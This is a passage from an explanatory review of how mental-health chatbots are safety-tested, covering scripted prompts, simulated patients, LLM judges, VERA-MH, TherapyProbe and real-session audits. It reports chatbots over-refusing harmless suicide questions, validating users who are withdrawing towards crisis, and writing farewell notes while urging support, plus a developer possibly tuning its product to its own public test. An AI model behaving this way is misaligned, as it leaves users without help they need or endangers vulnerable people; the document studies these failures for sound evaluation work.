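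With 25 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. Tone may have that large an effect on how warm a chatbot seems. But the study would be far too small to reliably detect tone's effect on depression, because chatbots as a whole reduce depression by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and tone could account for only part of that.

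The experiment wouldn't measure symptoms. It would exclude people in crisis, and one scripted conversation can't show how an alliance develops or whether it survives a misunderstanding. More trust might not be beneficial, either. Moshirpour and colleagues warn that users who take warmth as a sign of clinical competence may rely on a system for more than it can provide.

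## How are tone and safety tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Few mental-health chatbots reach a clinical trial like Therabot's. Researchers more often test them with written prompts, or use one language model to play the patient and another to grade the chatbot's replies. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk, but their results apply to real users only if the simulated patients behave like real people and the graders detect what a clinician would.

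### The stages of testing

Chandra and colleagues describe three stages of testing: bench tests with scripted scenarios, pilot studies with people, and trials that measure symptoms. Simulated patients extend the bench tests, and monitoring begins after release.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | Researchers send fixed messages and grade the replies | How the conversation would have continued |
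| Simulated patients | A language model plays a user and reacts to each reply | Whether real people would react that way |
| Pilot study | A small group uses the chatbot for a short time | Rare harms and lasting effects |
| Clinical trial | Researchers compare users' symptoms with a control group's | Rare harms, and use without supervision |
| Monitoring in use | Developers or auditors check real conversations | What happens to users afterwards |

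Most published research stops at the first stage, bench testing. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Yining Hua and colleagues in which 77% of studies of language-model chatbots had gone no further, and only 16% had tested clinical efficacy. Of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only one examined a chatbot's real-world implementation.

Even a good trial can't replace monitoring, because serious harm is rare. If none of n users comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 106 people, the size of the Therabot group, that upper limit is 2.8%, or 28,000 people per million users. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users with no cases of harm.

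Scripted prompts are still useful for comparing models because every model receives the same words. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used single scripted messages to compare how five models handled several kinds of crisis. They concluded that alignment and safety engineering mattered more than a model's size or whether its weights were public. But the easiest scripts no longer show differences between the models. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published test of plainly unsafe requests, Ash and the GPT-5 models all responded appropriately almost every time.

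Newer scripts are longer and subtler. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes 30 messages, one for each simulated day, in which a stressed and sleepless man drifts from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. The researchers sent them to fifteen models in late 2025, and one, Claude Opus 4.1, ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses 25 everyday messages from a young person and adds five warning signs, either spread through the conversation or all in one message near the end. Comparing the two versions tests whether a chatbot can connect warning signs that appear in separate messages. But in both scripts, the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot says.

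### When every reply passes and the conversation fails

Suppose the sleepless user from the first section talks to a chatbot for a week. On Monday they write that they cancelled dinner with their sister because they were too tired. The chatbot answers, "It makes sense to rest when you're this worn out." On Wednesday they write that they have stopped taking her calls because she asks too many questions, and the chatbot says, "Questions are hard when you're exhausted. It's all right to want some quiet."

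On Friday a user mentions that a neighbour has taken in their cat for good. The chatbot replies, "That sounds like a kind arrangement, and one less thing to carry." On Sunday the user writes, "Thank you for everything. I feel calm now. I think I'll finally sleep." The chatbot says it is so glad and that they deserve a good night's rest.

A grader who saw only one of these exchanges would probably pass it, because the reply is warm, fits the message and contains no dangerous advice. But over the week the user has withdrawn from their sister, given away a pet, become suddenly calm and said something close to goodbye. A clinician who had read every exchange would have asked about suicide by Friday at the latest. The chatbot never asks, and its approval makes each step of the withdrawal seem sensible.

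Chandra and colleagues also give an example, but in theirs one of the replies fails by itself. The simulated patient says that everyone would be better off without them, which already calls for a direct question about suicide, but the chatbot answers only that feeling like a burden is painful.

### TherapyProbe and EmoAgent

In TherapyProbe, the small language model Llama 3 8B plays the patient. Each patient has a condition such as depression, an attachment style and an attitude to therapy. The program tracks the patient's distress, trust in the chatbot and readiness to confide, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A dismissive reply raises distress and lowers trust, and an empathic one does the opposite. Before each message, the program chooses one of six moves for the patient, such as seeking validation, pushing back or revealing a crisis.

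The program treats the conversation as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next move, and looks for paths that end badly. The standard rule for this kind of search is to pick the move with the highest value of:

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is how often the program has reached this point in the conversation, n is how often it has tried this move from there, and c is a constant. The average reward makes the program return to moves that have led to failures, and the other term makes it explore moves it has rarely tried. The reward is 1.0 for a missed crisis, 0.8 for a spiral of validation, and 0.4 for empathy that turns mechanical.

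Chandra and colleagues tested three small, open-source mental-health chatbots. On 50 direct statements about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers call this a pass, although even the best chatbot failed on four statements. In longer conversations, the search found 67 distinct failures, compared with 29 when the patient's moves were random. The most common was the spiral of validation, with 19 cases. All three chatbots missed crises that the patient revealed indirectly.

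The 67 failures can't be read as a failure rate, because the program was designed to find failures. A language model detected them, and when it was tested on examples that people had labelled, about a quarter of its detections were wrong. Three practitioners read 12 of the transcripts and agreed in ten cases on whether there was a problem.

Chandra and colleagues' claim that constant validation made patients more hopeless is weaker still. Patients in the validation spirals did sound more hopeless by about the twelfth message than at the start. But the search earned rewards for steering patients into this kind of conversation, so some of them might have grown more hopeless whatever the chatbot said. The transcripts are better evidence that these chatbots kept validating a patient who was getting worse, which is a failure in itself.

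*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) measures changes in a simulated user's symptoms instead of rating the chatbot's replies. A language model plays a vulnerable user who talks to a character-based chatbot and answers standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 depression scale. Qiu and colleagues report that symptoms worsened in 34% of the simulations. They also built EmoGuard, a safeguard that intervenes during the conversation, and found that it significantly reduced the rate of deterioration.

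A simulated user's depression score is hard to interpret, though. Ben-Zion and colleagues raised GPT-4's anxiety score by putting distressing stories before the questions. A model that has just read a gloomy conversation may likewise give gloomy answers, even if the conversation wouldn't make a person depressed. EmoAgent can therefore identify chatbots worth investigating, but the 34% isn't an estimate of how many real users would get worse.

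### VERA-MH

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. Spring Health, which sells mental-health care to employers, led much of the work and published the code. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated users who vary in age, isolation, history and openness about suicidal thoughts. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low, and ten at no risk. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each.

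A judge model then rates the whole conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
- whether it asked about that risk
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of an AI

The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failures. If the judge answers "yes" to a question such as whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis resource, that settles the rating for that point, and the judge moves on to the next point. Developers can therefore see which behaviour lowered their chatbot's rating.

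*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version with clinicians' ratings. The team simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a panel of six, all licensed and employed by Spring Health, rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

The chatbots' most common serious failure was not establishing whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The judge found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations for this reason. The judge recorded a failure to give a specific round-the-clock crisis line in only 12%, so a test that looked only for a hotline number would have missed the more common failure.

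### Can language models grade other language models?

Studies conflict on how well language models can judge chatbot replies. For CounselBench (2025), Yahan Li and colleagues had 100 mental-health professionals evaluate answers by GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini and human therapists to real questions from a counselling forum. When language models graded the same answers, they consistently overrated the model-written ones and missed safety problems that the professionals had flagged, most notably unauthorized medical advice.

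VERA-MH's judge did much better. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the GPT-4o judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Chi and colleagues also found substantial agreement between clinically trained raters and two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5. These judges looked for nine behaviours, such as naming a feeling as understandable or agreeing with the writer's view of who was to blame. They first decided whether each behaviour was present, then rated how strong it was.

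The wording of the task probably explains part of the difference. A rater asked "How good is this reply?" can give a dangerous reply credit for being fluent and kind, which a specific question such as "Did the chatbot ask about suicide?" prevents. Belli and colleagues say that splitting their scoring guide into separate questions made both the clinicians and the judge more consistent. In a similar result from Lyu and colleagues, a model misapplied a rule about crisis lines but answered the underlying factual question correctly.

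But the VERA-MH judge still missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as a high potential for harm, depending on which model did the judging. With GPT-4o as the judge, misses and false alarms nearly balanced, at 61 and 53 out of 1,350 comparisons. The average score can therefore be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Those errors are a much bigger problem for finding a conversation in which someone was in danger than for ranking chatbots.

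Even the ranking is reliable only if the judge errs equally often with every chatbot. Bentley and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations but 0.71 on Gemini's. There were only 30 conversations for each, and other judges showed a similar pattern, so this isn't clear evidence that GPT-4o favours itself. Gemini's replies may be harder to rate. Agreement also seemed weaker when users disclosed less, which is when chatbots most need testing.

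The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. At least one of the three dissented in a quarter of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The researchers suggest making the definitions clearer, but experienced clinicians may also differ about what a chatbot should do.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the 810-conversation audit described earlier, reports a correlation of 0.9 between the risk scores of two judge models. This shows that the scores are repeatable, though two language models can miss the same risks. The study's judge also told risky conversations from safe ones almost perfectly, but the researchers had picked clear examples of each. The psychiatrist who checked the scores was a co-author of the paper.

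### What happens in real conversations

The audit of 20,000 Ash sessions by Stamatis and colleagues avoids the problem of invented patients. A language model picked out 800 sessions, and three of them were self-harm cases without crisis resources, so the researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800. Excluding those raises the rate to 0.56%, assuming that everything the classifier flagged was real.

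The two halves of the audit also used different rules for sending sessions to the clinicians. The language model read each September session four times, and one flag was enough to send it on, but a December session needed at least three flags. The number of flagged sessions fell from 576 to 224, and all three failures came from September. The lack of failures in December may partly reflect the stricter rule, which sent fewer doubtful cases to the clinicians.

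Stamatis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because nobody read the 19,200 unflagged sessions. If clinicians had read a random sample of 300 of them and found no missed cases, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged sessions were missed cases. That would still allow up to 192 missed cases, so setting a tighter limit would require reading several thousand sessions.

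An outside program could monitor every conversation instead. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such program, ASTRA, at Rush University Medical Center. ASTRA uses GPT-5 to check a whole transcript for eight kinds of risk, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. The team designed it for monitoring but tested it on 100 transcripts that three clinicians had invented, about half of which contained subtle signs of risk.

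| What ASTRA had to detect | Share it caught |
|---|---|
| User shows thoughts of self-harm | 100% |
| User shows thoughts of harming others | 94% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% |

ASTRA made at least one mistake in 22 of the 100 transcripts. It detected users in danger far more reliably than bad replies, and it did worst on the category closest to tone. The numbers are small (about 25 transcripts had a rude or inappropriate chatbot), but Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran general moderation systems on counselling transcripts. The people who set the correct answers had worked from ASTRA's instructions, so the figures measure how well it applies those definitions, not whether the definitions cover what upsets real users.

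### Developers that test their own products

Four of the six people who wrote the Ash audit work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Only the company could easily have provided the conversations, and it published its failures, so the audit is much better than no audit. But the team also chose the thresholds and decided what counted as a success.

Their comparison with other chatbots shows how much such choices matter. On 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time and GPT-5 did so 54% of the time. The paper's summary presents these figures as rates of harmful content, but some of the questions were harmless. The GPT models always gave direct answers to questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Ash did so only 5% of the time. Much of Ash's apparent advantage on this test could therefore be over-refusal by the standard of the earlier section on cautious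 guardrails. Ash's lead on another test, about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, is more convincing because graders checked whether the replies were harmful.

Spring Health has used VERA-MH on its own product, a chatbot that prepares members for their first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the chatbot scored 82 out of 100, up from 76, and outperformed general-purpose chatbots. The company improved the product after the first score showed its weaknesses. That is a sensible use of a test, but it makes the second score less independent, because the company may have learned to satisfy the test more than to help people. Belli and colleagues themselves warn of this, noting that the simulated users are public and don't change.

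October Health's *mental health concern recognition* reports that the company's companion chatbot, Luna, passed all 100 invented vignettes on signs of psychosis, with an average score of 7.99 out of 8. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the replies, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded them. The company says the test didn't cover longer conversations or the full app. Nearly every reply got full marks, so the test is too easy to show where the chatbot would fail.

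### Do simulated patients behave like people?

The first simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told them to write more like the person they were playing and to leave the conversation if the chatbot stopped being useful. Many then left, apparently frustrated.

Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how realistic the simulated users were. The average was 3.4 out of 5 for how the users' problems came across and 2.9 for how the users wrote. The clinicians' main complaint was repetition. But clinicians may not be able to judge realism here, because they know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot.

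A more serious problem is that the simulated users often didn't follow their instructions about how much to reveal. Clinicians' ratings of a user's openness matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. When their ratings of suicide risk didn't match, the user nearly always seemed less at risk than intended. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot treats someone who is guarded and at high risk of suicide may therefore be testing it with a simulated user who doesn't fit that description.

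Real users can also do things that simulated users rarely would, such as inventing a private code for self-harm, as one Ash user did. One remedy is to base the simulations on real behaviour. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), the non-profit Transluce did this for more than 50,000 simulated conversations about suicide, psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more lifelike. This protects privacy, but outsiders must rely on what the companies chose to share.

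Long-term use is harder to simulate. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 60 sessions with each simulated user, some of whom go through a crisis and later insist that they are well without giving any reason to believe it. This tests whether a chatbot remembers the crisis and asks about it at the right moment. VERA-MH treats every conversation as new, so it can't detect a failure like the one in the invented week above if the user opens a new chat each day.

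### Hotline numbers and tone

Many tests count a reply as safe if it gives a crisis resource. This is easy to check but ignores tone, so a cold reply with a hotline number would pass. In one of the three failures in the Ash audit, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but gave no hotline number. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation, though one grateful message doesn't prove that the chatbot handled it safely.

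Nepal and colleagues found that nearly every chatbot now mentions a crisis line when a user is explicit about suicide, so testing for this no longer distinguishes between chatbots. A reply can also pass this test and still be harmful. Transluce found that models increasingly combine help and harm in one reply, for example by urging the user to seek support while also writing the farewell note they asked for. Axios notes that this is still an improvement on older models, which were more likely to produce such material without expressing concern.

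VERA-MH includes tone as one of its five points. A reply that shames the user, or validates them in a way that could cause harm, gets the worst rating. One that is merely robotic or repetitive counts as having low potential for harm. That may be right for a single reply, but if coldness makes people stop confiding, as some users suggested in interviews with Tang and colleagues, it could do more harm than the rating implies.

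The model that is best at avoiding harm can also differ from the one that responds best overall. The company mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six models on them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. According to GeekWire, GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, though it wasn't always proactive enough, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and responded most like a clinician. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise found that reducing one kind of risk could make another worse, which a single safety score would hide.

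There is also no agreement on who should judge tone. Users know best whether a reply felt warm, but the public raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often failed to notice when a warm reply endorsed the writer's view. Clinicians notice more, but they read the reply calmly and as outsiders. An LLM judge whose ratings of supportiveness match clinicians' ratings can reproduce their opinion at scale, but its score can't show how the reply felt to the user.

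### Results on newer models

Companies replace models faster than researchers can publish. The chatbots tested in TherapyProbe were small and already old when the study came out in 2026, and the VERA-MH validation used GPT-4o and GPT-5. By May 2026, Belli and colleagues had run the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and newer models have come out since.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Transluce's August 2026 tests of dozens of models on 14 kinds of behaviour. Transluce found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as suicide-themed fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Pulipaka and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-6 Astra, and Nepal and colleagues later found subtler failures of this kind too.

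Newer models aren't always safer, so researchers can't estimate a new model's safety by adjusting old results upwards. When Stamatis and colleagues sent the same self-harm prompts to three OpenAI models, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. A competitor of OpenAI ran that test, but OpenAI's own safety scores on self-harm also fell from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol.

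Many of these tests also bypass the app that people use. VERA-MH sends messages straight to the model and grades only the text, so it misses crisis banners and any staff who might step in. An app may therefore be safer than its model's result suggests, or less safe if the developer gives the model a careless system prompt. Each new model would need its own tests, ideally run on the finished app. Cost is not much of an obstacle to testing the model alone. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues put the price of a full VERA-MH run at about $220.
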